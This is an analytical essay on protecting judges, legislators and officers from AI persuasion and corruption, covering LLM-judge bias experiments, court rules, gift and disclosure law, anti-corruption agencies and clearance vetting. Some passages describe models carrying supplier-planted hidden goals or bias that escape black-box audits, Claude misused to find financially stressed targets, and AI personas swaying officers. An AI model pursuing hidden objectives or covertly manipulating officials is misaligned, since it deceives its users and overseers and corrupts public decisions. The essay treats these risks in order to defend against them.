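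| Models acting as judge | Better advocate wins, on average | Ruling changes when the order is reversed | Ruling changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, closed (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro) | 60–63% | 11–18% | 7–19% |
| Large, open-weight (DeepSeek 3.1, Qwen3-32B) | 64–70% | 16–26% | 74–93% |
| Small, closed (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano) | 58–70% | 22–58% | 29–82% |
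| Small, open-weight (Mistral Small, Magistral Small, Qwen3-8B) | 60–63% | 28–38% | 72–86% |

A 60% win rate for the better advocate is not a fault in itself, because good advocates sway human judges too and the better advocate may have had better legal points. The experiment has no comparable figure for human judges. The effect of the order in which a model reads the two sides is harder to excuse. GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting was the hardest to sway when it read both sides, but it changed its ruling in 58% of trials when their order changed, so it was probably choosing almost at random.

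The last column matters most for applications for search warrants and wiretaps, where the judge hears only from the government. A court may prefer an open-weight model because it can run one on its own computers and keep the case confidential. But the open-weight models in this test were swayed by a one-sided argument far more often than the large closed models.

Arguing with an assistant is a poor way to test its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling in 11% to 18% of trials when the prompt included only the opposing argument, and in 55% to 66% when the prompt also included its own earlier ruling, as in a continuing chat.

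A wealthy litigant who knows which model a court uses could run hundreds of draft briefs through it and file the one that wins most often. Rules against private contact with judges would not forbid this, since the other side would receive the brief and could answer it.

### Is a chatbot's answer an ex parte communication?

The National Center for State Courts gives two reasons why a judge who consults a chatbot might break Rule 2.9. The chatbot's answer could count as a communication made outside the parties' presence, and a judge who relied on it could be investigating the case herself. The Center adds that a program offering an opinion on legal policy could be an improper outside influence under a separate rule.

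Judges have long had help that the parties never see. A law clerk writes the judge a private memo on who should win, and Rule 2.9 allows it. A legal database ranks its results by a formula that neither side can inspect, and lawyers don't treat a search as a private communication.

The comparison with a clerk is weak in one important respect. A clerk works for the judge, has ethical duties to the court and can withdraw from a case that involves a relative. A chatbot's supplier may serve thousands of judges and may itself be a party to lawsuits before them, as OpenAI and Google have been. The comparison with a database is more accurate when the tool returns published cases, which both sides can read, but it no longer holds once the tool starts drawing conclusions.

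It therefore makes more sense to classify each use of a chatbot by what the judge asks for than to treat all uses alike. Asking for precedents is research, while asking whether armed groups are really gathering near the capital is investigating the facts. Asking who should win the case resembles consulting an outside expert, which the rule permits only if the parties know about it and can respond.

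In a 2024 insurance case, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He published the questions and answers with his opinion, so anyone could examine them, but the parties had no chance to respond before the court ruled.

One judge in the Northwestern survey doesn't use AI tools, but the judge's spouse does and passes on the findings. If those findings concern a pending case, the judge has a problem under Rule 2.9 even if a chatbot's answer doesn't count as a communication, because the rule's ban applies to contact with anyone, including a spouse.

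Legislators and officers have no equivalent rule. A senator may ask a chatbot how to vote, just as she may ask a friend. Their protection has to come from how their institutions buy and monitor AI assistants.

### Approved tools and retained logs

An approved list lets an institution check a tool's security and negotiate its terms. A parliament could require its supplier to show the parliament's technical staff the assistant's standing instructions and announce every change. But approval doesn't stop people from using something else, as Neals' intern did. It also gives an attacker a single target. In Forethought's scenario, plotters can mislead a whole army because everyone consults the same adviser.

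Whoever sets the conditions for approving an assistant gains influence too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Neutrality is a reasonable requirement for a public tool, but the order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, so a company that wants contracts has a reason to adopt the current government's idea of neutrality. The order applies to executive agencies. Courts and legislatures should write their own conditions.

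Logs let investigators reconstruct what an assistant told an official. Under the EU's AI Act, tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law are high-risk. Once the rules for these tools take effect, the tools must log their operation automatically, and courts must keep any logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short, because an appeal can take longer. The Act has no equivalent category for a legislator's assistant, and it exempts military systems.

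A useful log of a judge's use of an AI assistant would contain the question, the documents, the answer, and the version of the model and its instructions. It would also reveal the judge's tentative thinking, so if the executive branch held the logs, it could learn how she was leaning before she ruled. The court should therefore hold the logs itself and open them only for a specific complaint, with the approval of someone other than the judge under investigation.

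### Telling the parties

In their interim guidance of July 2025, the US federal courts suggest only that people who use AI consider whether to disclose it. Sarah Smith, an Illinois judge, went further and disclosed her own use in a standing order, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use*. She explained that she treats AI as a "productivity tool" and never delegates decisions to it. She mainly uses CoCounsel, a legal assistant from Thomson Reuters, to research the law, organise complex cases and look for weaknesses in rulings.

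Lawyers can learn from a judge's order how she uses an AI assistant, but not what it said about their case. Where an AI answer affects a finding of fact or a legal conclusion, she could send it to both sides and let them respond before she rules. Sending them every query would slow the court down and reveal her deliberations. Naming the tool is also risky, because a litigant could then rehearse arguments on the same model. A log of her exchanges with the assistant matters more when a warrant is secret, because disclosure has to wait until the search or wiretap is over.

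### Forming a view first

Mor Naaman, an information scientist who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. That ensures the starting idea is his, but people who form their own view first can still be swayed. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the two answers differed, participants switched to the AI's about a third of the time.

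Judging faces is very different from deciding a case, and people with training and time to think may be harder to sway. The stronger reason to write down a view before consulting an assistant is that a judge who has drafted a tentative ruling can see what changed afterward and check whether anything in the record justifies the change. An officer who has ten minutes to act on an order may not have time for this.

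### Several suppliers and outside audits

Using assistants from several companies protects against one supplier's hidden instruction. If half an army's officers used a different adviser, the plotters in Forethought's scenario would have to hack both. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. The models in Suttle and Lillis' experiment consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates often disagreed with each other, so this is only a hint that models from different companies judge arguments alike in ways that lawyers don't. An omission in the source documents would also mislead every assistant that read them.

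Outside auditors can look for concealed bias by giving a model matched questions in which only the party or the politician changes. This should reveal a crude slant, but it could miss one that a supplier had designed to appear only in rare circumstances, such as a question about one particular law. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not.

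Courts and parliaments usually have only a customer's access, so they would have to negotiate for more before signing a contract. They would also need to repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the model or its instructions, which could be often. For example, Google withdrew one of the models that Suttle and Lillis were testing before they had finished their experiments.

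## Gift bans, financial disclosure and anti-corruption agencies

Someone can still bribe a judge to ignore an unbiased AI assistant and the complete case record. To prevent this, states restrict what officials may accept, own and earn, and try to catch those who break the rules.

Suppose a defence contractor lends a senator on the armed services committee a ski lodge every winter. A rule has to forbid the loan or require her to declare it. Someone then has to compare her declaration with other evidence, such as photographs of her at the lodge. If the two don't match, an investigator who can demand bank and travel records has to find out why, and a prosecutor has to be willing to take her to court. Even a strict gift ban achieves little if nobody checks the declarations, or if careful auditors find a violation but the prosecutor answers to a president who likes how the senator votes.

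### What American officials may take and own

US federal law treats the three kinds of gatekeeper differently.

| Rule | Members of Congress | Federal judges | Generals and admirals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | In general nothing from lobbyists; from others, under $50 a time and under $100 a year per source | In general nothing from people with business before the court, though ordinary hospitality is allowed | Up to $20 a time and $50 a year from a contractor |
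| Declarations | Public, every year | Public, every year | Public, every year |
| Shares | May own them and vote on bills that affect them | Must withdraw from cases involving a company whose shares they own | Must stay out of matters that affect their investments, with exemptions for small holdings |
| Lobbying after leaving | Senators wait two years and House members one before lobbying Congress | No waiting period | One or two years, depending on rank, before lobbying the Defense Department |

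The differences partly reflect the work. A judge who owns shares in a party can leave the case to a colleague, and a general can usually pass a contract decision to another officer. A senator can't hand her vote to anyone, and if she abstained on every bill that touched her investments, her state would often lose that vote. Selling the investments removes the conflict and lets her keep voting. Judges and executive officials who sell to avoid a conflict can postpone the tax on their gains, but Congress has not given its own members that incentive.

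Among officers, only generals and admirals file public financial disclosures. A lieutenant colonel files at most a confidential form, even when commanding the battalion nearest the capital, whose troops a coup plotter might need.

A waiting period makes a promised lobbying job a weaker bribe, because the reward comes later and the firm may withdraw the offer before then. But a former member of Congress can advise lobbyists as soon as she leaves office, as long as she doesn't contact her old colleagues herself.

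### Gifts with no agreement

A $50 limit is based on the assumption that small gifts do little harm. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) tested that assumption in a laboratory. One participant, the decision-maker, chose between two sellers' products on behalf of another, the client, and earned the same wage whatever she chose. The products were lotteries with different payouts. Before anyone knew which was better, one seller received a token, which he could keep or give to the decision-maker, for whom it was worth double. Everyone was anonymous and got new partners each round, so the seller couldn't ask for anything in return or promise more later.

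When gifts were impossible, decision-makers chose the product the client preferred 92% of the time. After a gift, almost half chose the giver's product even when it was clearly worse, compared with under 10% without gifts. The decision-makers knew what the gift was for. When participants were buying for themselves, a gift had no effect if the giver's product was much worse, so decision-makers were returning the favour at the client's expense.

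Telling the client about the gift and the choice made almost no difference. Tripling the gift's size lowered the share who favoured the giver from 68% to 50%. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that people take a large gift for granted and feel less grateful for it. The published version, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), concludes more cautiously that disclosure and size limits "may be ineffective".

Sellers who could have given a gift but didn't were also at a disadvantage. When their product was the better one, decision-makers chose it less than 60% of the time, down from over 90%. Where gifts are customary, an honest company may feel it has to give them too.

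The participants were 740 students in Munich, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017). They risked nothing by favouring a seller, while a judge who favours one side can lose her reputation and be overturned on appeal, so the experiment can't show how much a lunch would influence a real judge. It does suggest that a cap on gifts from interested parties is a weak substitute for a ban, and Schmidt told the Association that some fields should abolish gifts.

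### When a gift becomes a crime

American bribery law mostly covers exchanges in which an official takes a benefit in return for using her office. The Supreme Court has narrowed that law twice in recent years.

Virginia governor Bob McDonnell and his wife took more than $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his company's food supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him, hosted an event and spoke to officials. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out McDonnell's corruption conviction, because an "official act" has to be a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power. Arranging a meeting isn't enough by itself, though pressing another official to make such a decision can be.

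A ruling, a vote on a bill and a military order all meet this test, so bribery law still covers the core of a gatekeeper's work. The decision mainly makes it harder to prosecute the sale of access. A legislator who accepts a watch from a lobbyist and introduces him to the committee chair may break the gift rules, but prosecutors will struggle to prove bribery.

In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the main federal statute on bribing state and local officials doesn't cover a reward paid after an official act unless the official had agreed to it beforehand. James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, when the city bought garbage trucks from a local dealer for about $1.1 million. The next year the dealer paid him $13,000, which Snyder said was for consulting. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, feared that the government's reading could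 turn a thank-you gift to a teacher into a serious federal crime. Justice Jackson, dissenting, pointed out that the statute's text includes officials who intend to be "rewarded".

A separate statute still forbids such rewards to federal judges and members of Congress. State law now largely determines whether state judges and legislators may receive them. A company known for rewarding officials who help it may not need to make any agreement with them in advance.

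Singapore has a simpler law that forbids public servants to take valuable things from people they deal with officially. In 2024 a court sentenced S. Iswaran, a former transport minister, to a year in prison, mostly for accepting gifts such as flights and tickets. Prosecutors had dropped the original corruption charges and didn't have to prove that he gave anything in return.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that US Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas had for two decades accepted luxury holidays from Harlan Crow, a property developer and Republican donor, mostly without declaring them. Thomas said colleagues had advised him that he didn't have to report hospitality from close friends who had no business before the Court. ProPublica also found that Justice Samuel Alito had flown to a fishing lodge in Alaska in 2008 on the private jet of Paul Singer, whose hedge fund later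 had a case before the Court. Alito said he hadn't known of Singer's link to the case and that the rules hadn't required him to report the flight.

No public evidence shows that these gifts changed a vote. But litigants can't ask a justice to withdraw over a gift they don't know about, so non-disclosure also keeps the recusal rules from working. The federal judiciary clarified in March 2023 that judges must declare travel by private jet. In January 2025 its governing body declined to refer Thomas to the Justice Department and doubted that it had the authority to refer a justice.

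### Do declarations work?

*Disclosure by Politicians* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2010) is the widest comparison of disclosure rules, covering the law in 175 countries. The researchers also tried to get the completed forms of five legislators in each country with public disclosure. They obtained forms in only 55 countries, although 109 required some disclosure.

Countries that made legislators' financial declarations public had better government by several measures, including lower perceived corruption, even after accounting for income and democracy. Disclosure to parliament alone had no consistent link with better government. Declaring the sources of wealth was more consistently linked with better government than declaring the amount. Voters can better judge which bills to watch if they know a legislator owns shares in a mining company than if they know only that the legislator has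 $2 million.

These are correlations from 2008, and cleaner governments may be more willing to publish declarations. Djankov and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from having a strong unit to check declarations, which seems to contradict the view that verification matters. However, they scored each unit's legal powers, such as whether it could impose penalties, and an agency may never use the powers it has.

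Russia offers better evidence of cause and effect because a disclosure law reached local councils in 2015, and different towns voted in different years. *New Research on the Effect of Income and Asset Disclosures* (Szakonyi, 2021) compares candidates who stood just before the change with those who stood just after it, 446,503 in total. About a quarter of sitting councillors chose not to run again once they would have to declare their finances. Fewer candidates came from cash businesses where tax evasion is easy. The effect was stronger where independent journalists could work and the authorities had the resources to check declarations.

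Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019), in *Financial disclosure and political selection*, found something similar in Indian states. After disclosure began, incumbents were 13 percentage points more likely to leave, and those who stayed were more likely to win. Some honest people may have left to protect their privacy. Neither study shows that the remaining politicians took fewer bribes.

Financial declarations can also help a government control legislators. In *Corruption and Co-Optation in Autocracy*, Szakonyi (2024) checked the declarations of members of the Duma, Russia's lower house, against data on who owned and used luxury cars. Of the 1,034 deputies who served between 2007 and 2021, 24% had hidden income or assets. These deputies attended fewer votes, and those from opposition parties supported the government's bills more often than their colleagues did. Szakonyi argues that the authorities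 overlook corruption by deputies who cause them no trouble. Law enforcement can see Russian declarations in full, including the large part that is hidden from the public.

The pattern could have another cause, since a deputy who entered politics to get rich may care little about how he votes. The danger also exists in democracies. In February 2025 the US Justice Department told prosecutors to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, while keeping the option to charge him again. Several prosecutors resigned. Judge Dale Ho wrote that the dismissal looked like a trade for help with immigration enforcement, but Adams and the department denied any such deal. Ho dismissed the case permanently so that nobody could use the charges to pressure the mayor.

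### Share trading in Congress

The STOCK Act of 2012 requires members of the US Congress to report share trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days, and confirms that insider-trading law applies to them. The usual fine for a late report is $200. Business Insider counted at least 78 members of the 2021–22 Congress who had broken the reporting rules. Prosecutors have never charged a member under the Act, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to limit stock purchases by members of Congress* (2026).

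The House passed a tougher bill in July 2026 by 232 votes to 198. It would have stopped members, their spouses and dependent children from buying shares in publicly traded companies. They could have kept shares they already owned, but would have had to give at least seven days' public notice before selling them. Grayer (2026) reports in *House passes bill to restrict lawmaker stock trading* that a member who broke the rules would have forfeited the profit and paid $2,000 or 10% of the trade's value, whichever was greater.

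A ban on buying shares would prevent one cheap kind of bribe, the stock tip, which requires no payment to the legislator. But the bill let members buy shares in private companies, so a founder could still offer a friendly senator an early stake. It also let members keep their existing holdings, so a senator with a fortune in oil shares could still vote on oil taxes.

The bill didn't apply to the president. Donald Trump had disclosed more than 3,600 buy and sell orders in the first three months of 2026, many in companies that his decisions affected, according to AP's *House votes to limit stock trading by members of Congress* (2026). Republicans had also attached a requirement that voters show photo identification, which most Democrats opposed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block bill to limit lawmakers' stock trades* reports that on 30 September the bill got 53 of the 60 votes it needed in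 the Senate. The 2012 rules therefore remain in force, although leaders of both parties say they want stricter ones.

### Five anti-corruption agencies

Ordinary police and prosecutors often can't investigate powerful people, because those people control their careers. Many countries have therefore set up a separate agency.

| Agency | Powers | Who chooses its head | Funding | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
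| Hong Kong, 1974 | Arrests and investigates; the justice department prosecutes | The governor; since 1997 Beijing, on the chief executive's nomination | Own budget within the government's | Broke up organised police corruption |
| Singapore, 1952 | Arrests and investigates; the public prosecutor decides on charges | The president, on the government's advice | Part of the prime minister's office | Still strong |
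| Indonesia, 2002 | Investigates and prosecutes, with wiretaps | Parliament, from the president's shortlist | State budget | Weakened in 2019 |
| Romania, 2002 | Prosecutors who direct their own investigations | The president, on the justice minister's proposal | A separate line in the prosecution service's budget | Lost its chief in 2018 |
| Ukraine, 2015 | One body investigates, another prosecutes and a special court tries | For the investigators, the cabinet, from a shortlist by a panel that includes foreign nominees | State budget, with pay set by law | Lost independence in July 2025 and regained it nine days later |

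Hong Kong set up its anti-corruption agency after a senior police officer, Peter Godber, fled to Britain while under investigation for a fortune he couldn't explain. The agency was separate from the police and reported directly to the governor. When police officers stormed its offices in 1977, the governor granted an amnesty for most older offences, but the agency survived. Singapore's bureau was strong because its government wanted it to succeed and paid officials well.

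Hong Kong and Singapore were both small and increasingly rich, with courts that could convict a senior official. Hong Kong's governor also had no party of local politicians to protect. Few countries can copy those conditions. In both systems the agency answered to the head of the executive, which helps it pursue a corrupt police sergeant but is much less useful when the leader is corrupt. Singapore changed its constitution in 1991 so that the bureau's director can continue an inquiry with the president's consent if the prime minister refuses to allow it. Since 2021, Hong Kong's agency has also arrested people under a new election law for urging others to cast blank ballots.

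Indonesia's anti-corruption commission won convictions against almost everyone it prosecuted in its early years, including many legislators. In September 2019 parliament passed a law that made the commission's staff civil servants and created a supervisory board whose permission it needed for wiretaps and searches. Students protested in many cities, but the law remained in force. The Constitutional Court later struck down the permission requirement. By then the commission was about to dismiss dozens of employees, including well-known investigators, who had failed a test of loyalty to the state. It still makes arrests, including that of a deputy minister in 2025.

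Romania's anti-corruption directorate prosecuted ministers, legislators and judges under Laura Codruța Kövesi. In 2018 the justice minister demanded her removal, and the president refused until the Constitutional Court ordered him to comply. A new unit also took over cases against judges and prosecutors. Kövesi became the EU's first chief prosecutor, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that her dismissal had violated her rights. The ruling party's leader, Liviu Dragnea, still went to prison in 2019. Kövesi's critics fairly complained that prosecutors had relied on secret agreements that gave the domestic intelligence service a role in criminal cases.

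### Ukraine's agencies since July 2025

Ukraine's two main anti-corruption agencies are the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU), which investigates, and a specialised prosecutor's office (SAPO). On 21 July 2025 the security service and other authorities searched about 70 places linked to the agencies, alleging that some staff had worked for Russia. The next day parliament passed a law that let the prosecutor general give NABU instructions, move its cases to other bodies or close them at the defence's request, according to Népszava's *Volodimir Zelenszkijnek tetszik a hatalom*. He could also reassign SAPO's cases to other prosecutors.

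People protested in the streets, which is rare in wartime, and the EU objected. Ukraine hoped to join the EU and needed billions of dollars in Western aid. On 31 July parliament restored the agencies' independence. Two days later, the agencies announced a bribery case over overpriced military drones that involved a serving legislator, according to The Independent's *Ukrainian anti-corruption agencies uncover drone procurement graft scheme* (2025).

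The July law would have made it easy to stop much of what the agencies did next. NABU exposed an alleged $100 million scheme at the state nuclear company that involved ministers and a former business partner of President Volodymyr Zelensky. By spring 2026, about 50 legislators faced charges or trial in NABU cases, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's anti-corruption chief caught between pressure to halt probes and expectations* (2026). The business partner, however, had left the country and can't be convicted while he is beyond the reach of the courts.

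Ruslan Kravchenko was the prosecutor general who would have gained control of the cases. He lost his job and fled Ukraine in September 2026 amid speculation that NABU might charge him, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's unfinished fight to reform its law enforcement agencies* (2026). NABU had just charged one of his senior prosecutors in an inquiry into a criminal network that allegedly ran scam call centres and trafficked drugs.

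The pressure has since become less direct. A group of civil society organisations told the European Commission in 2026 that the agencies' results had improved in 2025, but that harassment of agency staff was systematic and most often involved the security service. A law that guarantees independence doesn't prevent detectives from becoming more cautious. SAPO's head has admitted that some now take more care in cases against security officers and senior officials, according to European Pravda's *Что должен сделать Киев для выполнения требований ЕС в антикоре* (2026).

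In November 2026 Serhiy Duka, a security service general whom two Ukrainian anti-corruption agencies had charged with helping organised crime, said his own unit had been overseeing investigations of both agencies' heads (The Kyiv Independent's *Facing charges, SBU general goes all-in against anti-graft agencies investigating him* (2026)). He denies the charge. The two heads said they were the targets of a coordinated smear campaign. Zelensky said he was trying to support the agencies but couldn't lawfully interfere (The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says he holds no power over agencies pressuring Ukraine's anti-corruption institutions*).

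NABU's director, Semen Kryvonos, said public trust was the only thing protecting the agencies (The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies say they face smear campaign*). The comparison with Indonesia suggests he is only partly right. Large crowds supported the agency in both countries, but foreign governments could threaten only Ukraine with a serious loss. Romania had crowds and EU pressure, and still lost its chief prosecutor. Three cases are too few to establish what protects an agency, but they give little reason to rely on legal independence alone.

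An agency with these powers can become a threat to legislators and judges. According to UNN's *NABU, SAPO and HACC are turning into a "parallel government"*, The Economist argued in 2026 that Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies had become a "parallel government" whose access to private lives could become a political weapon. Poland's bureau is a stronger example. It bought the phone spyware Pegasus, which was used against an opposition senator while he was running his party's 2019 election campaign. UNN reports that Poland decided in 2026 to disband the bureau. Trials in an independent court, a fixed term for the agency's head and outside approval of wiretaps make such abuse harder without giving the government control over whom the agency investigates.

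### What AI changes for bribers and auditors

A briber first has to find out what an official needs. In Anthropic's Syrian case, the operator used Claude to look for people under financial stress, though they weren't officials. The same method could work on a judge if data about the judge's debts is for sale.

Other uses are still conjecture, such as using software to split a large payment into many small ones. American campaign committees generally have to name only donors who have given more than $200, so someone could send a legislator's campaign $199 in the name of each of 500 invented supporters. People have long used false donors without AI, and each false donor needs a working payment card, which is harder to fake than a letter.

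Favours that aren't money may be the bigger problem. Gift rules usually value a favour at its market price, and AI lowers the price of writing, research and publicity, so these favours may count for less. Someone who wants a judge's goodwill could use software to fill bookshop websites with praise for her memoir. Her royalties would rise without anyone giving her anything directly, and she might not know who was responsible until they told her. A general would also have nothing to declare if a chatbot persona told him every evening that only he could save the country, or if it simply argued well.

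Auditors already automate some checks. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers built a program called Rosie to flag suspicious expense claims by members of Congress. Ukraine automatically compares officials' declarations with government registers, and Szakonyi's study shows how much a simple comparison with car records can reveal. A language model could extend such checks to land deeds, company filings and holiday photographs, in many languages and for every official instead of a sample.

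A commenter under Szakonyi's 2021 article doubted that this would catch clever offenders, because few corrupt officials would register an undeclared car in their own name. He preferred to look for people living beyond their declared income. Szakonyi's later study partly addresses his objection by including cars that deputies used as well as those they owned. Wealth held in a cousin's name or through an offshore company is still harder to find. False matches are also a risk, since a program that flags a judge because she shares a name with a property developer could harm her before anyone corrects the error.

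Whoever runs the checks also learns which legislators have something to hide. If only the government has the results, it can use them as leverage, as Szakonyi thinks the Russian authorities do with their files, but quickly and across a whole parliament. Publishing the declarations, with home addresses removed, lets journalists and opposition parties run the same checks, so the government can't secretly save a discrepancy to use when it needs a legislator's vote.

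## Security clearance vetting and continuous checks

Some of what a state wants to know about an official is too private to publish in a declaration. To decide whether to give an officer a security clearance, which would let her read classified information, the United States asks about her debts, her drinking and her relatives abroad, and keeps the answers confidential. Clearances exist to protect secrets, not an officer's judgment about whether to pass on an order. The two aims overlap, because a debt or an affair that might lead her to sell documents might also lead her to obey a blackmailer.

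### From questionnaire to clearance

An American officer gets a clearance in three steps:

1. She fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It asks where she has lived and worked, whom she knows abroad, what she owes, and whether she has used drugs or broken the law. Lying on it is a crime.
2. Investigators check her answers against police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview her and people who know her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work, and some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test.
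3. An adjudicator, an official trained to weigh the findings, decides whether to grant the clearance under 13 guidelines.

Three of the security clearance guidelines deal most directly with inducement. Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers relatives, property or business abroad that someone could use to pressure the person being vetted. Guideline F, on finances, covers unpaid debts and wealth she can't explain. Guideline E, on personal conduct, covers dishonesty and anything she is hiding that a blackmailer could use against her. Other guidelines cover allegiance, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct. Adjudicators are supposed to consider the whole person, so a medical debt that she is steadily repaying need not count against her. But they must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

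### What sets off an alert

The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances every ten, so an officer could run up serious debts in between without anyone noticing. Continuous vetting replaces those reinvestigations with automated, ongoing checks of records. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, by October 2021.

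The continuous vetting system searches criminal, terrorism, credit and foreign travel records, reports of suspicious financial transactions, and public records such as bankruptcies. When it finds something, staff at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) first check that the record belongs to the right person and that the government didn't already know about it. If the information is new and serious, investigators gather the facts and an adjudicator decides whether the clearance holder keeps access.

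The wider reform, called Trusted Workforce 2.0, began in 2018 and is unfinished. *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a Homeland Security News Wire essay by a former intelligence executive, cites official figures from early 2025 showing that even the fastest 90% of new Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average, against a goal of 114. Jamison's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Congress's auditors were still pressing the Director of National Intelligence's office to act on their vetting recommendations. Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026) reports that contractors have asked for figures on how DCSA handles alerts, and that the agency was collecting more information in September.

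DCSA hopes AI will shorten background checks. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official says the agency wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and bring them to a human. That could free investigators for difficult cases, but it also means software helps determine what the human sees.

Automated checks can only find what leaves a record. If a colonel spends her evenings talking to an AI persona that slowly convinces her the elected government is illegitimate, those conversations won't cause a missed loan payment or an arrest. Clearance holders have to report many foreign contacts, but she has no reason to report a friend who claims to live in Ohio. Someone could also trigger false alerts by taking out loans in her name, in the hope that her superiors suspend her access while they investigate. There seems to be no public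 case of this, though identity thieves already take out loans in other people's names.

### Officials who need no clearance

Members of Congress and federal judges can see classified information by virtue of their office, without a clearance investigation. The FBI investigates judicial nominees' backgrounds before the Senate votes, but once confirmed, judges serve for life without continuous vetting.

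The reason is the separation of powers. The Constitution sets the qualifications for Congress, and voters choose among the people who meet them. If a president's officials could deny clearances to senators and judges, they could keep a senator from overseeing the agencies they run, or remove a judge from a case about secret surveillance by finding fault with her finances. Congress and the courts therefore have to police their own members, mainly through the disclosure and recusal rules described earlier.

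Members of Congress and federal judges don't need security clearances, but their aides and law clerks do if they handle classified material. The executive branch decides whether to grant those clearances. If a senator can read a secret report but can't show it to her own expert, she is less able to check the agency that wrote it.

### What made Americans spy

Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), written for a Defense Department research centre, covers 173 Americans who had spied or tried to since 1947. Money was a common motive during the Cold War, but divided loyalties became more important later. Of those who began after 1990, two-thirds volunteered and 80% received no payment. An earlier study from the same project, by Herbig and Martin Wiskoff, found that more than a quarter of spies had gone through a crisis such as a divorce or a death in the months before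 they began. This supports checking people throughout their careers, though divorce is also extremely common among people who never spy.

The studies include only spies whom the authorities identified, and they concern people who passed on secrets, not officials who changed a decision.

The case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, suggests where vetting fails. Ames began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and received more than $2 million. He bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a salary below $70,000, and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. A colleague reported his spending in 1989, but the CIA was slow to follow up, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. Continuous vetting might have flagged him sooner, but someone would still have had to act on the alert.

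It would have done much less against Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba. Cuban intelligence appealed to her anger at American policy in Central America and recruited her before she joined the agency in 1985, which makes hers the closest of the three cases to influence by argument. She took little money beyond expenses, so her bank records would have revealed almost nothing. She passed a polygraph in 1994, and although a colleague reported his suspicions in 1996, she kept spying until 2001.

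Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with online friends, apparently to impress them. His school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons. Investigators knew about troubling comments from his school days, but the Air Force's inspector general found that nobody had told his unit. His supervisors twice told him in 2022 to stop looking into intelligence he didn't need for his job, yet he kept his access until his arrest in April 2023. Officials already had much of the warning evidence, so collecting more data would not by itself have stopped him.

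### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Improving vetting with a more accurate test is harder than it looks. The US National Research Council, which advised the government on scientific questions, explained why in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined an agency that gives a polygraph test to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and assumed that the polygraph was more accurate than the evidence justified.

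The agency can choose how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails. The first two rows of the table use the Council's numbers. The third describes a hypothetical test that catches 90% of spies and flags 1% of innocent people.

| Test | Spies caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
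| Polygraph set to spare the innocent | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |
| Much better test | 9 of 10 | About 100 | 8% |

The better test still flags about 11 innocent people for every spy. Deepfake detectors have the same problem because fake calls are rare, and spies are even rarer, at one for every 999 innocent employees. For half of the flagged people to be spies, the test could wrongly flag no more than 9 innocent people, an error rate below 0.1%.

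False alarms are tolerable when the next step is quick and harmless, such as a second look at a bank record. They do much more damage when the agency sidelines everyone who fails. An agency that did this at the strict setting in the Council's example would lose 16% of its innocent staff and still have two spies in place, whom colleagues might now trust more because they had passed. The Council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for agencies to rely on for screening employees.

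### Scoring how easily an official can be swayed

An agency worried about AI persuasion might want to test officers for susceptibility. To assess susceptibility to inducement, it could look at debts, gambling or an expensive divorce, most of which vetting already covers. Susceptibility to persuasion is harder to measure. In 2018, David Modic, Ross Anderson and Jussi Palomäki published a questionnaire on traits such as self-control, liking for risk and need for consistency, and compared people's scores with their own reports about scams. An agency could also have a chatbot argue with officers and record how much each officer's views changed.

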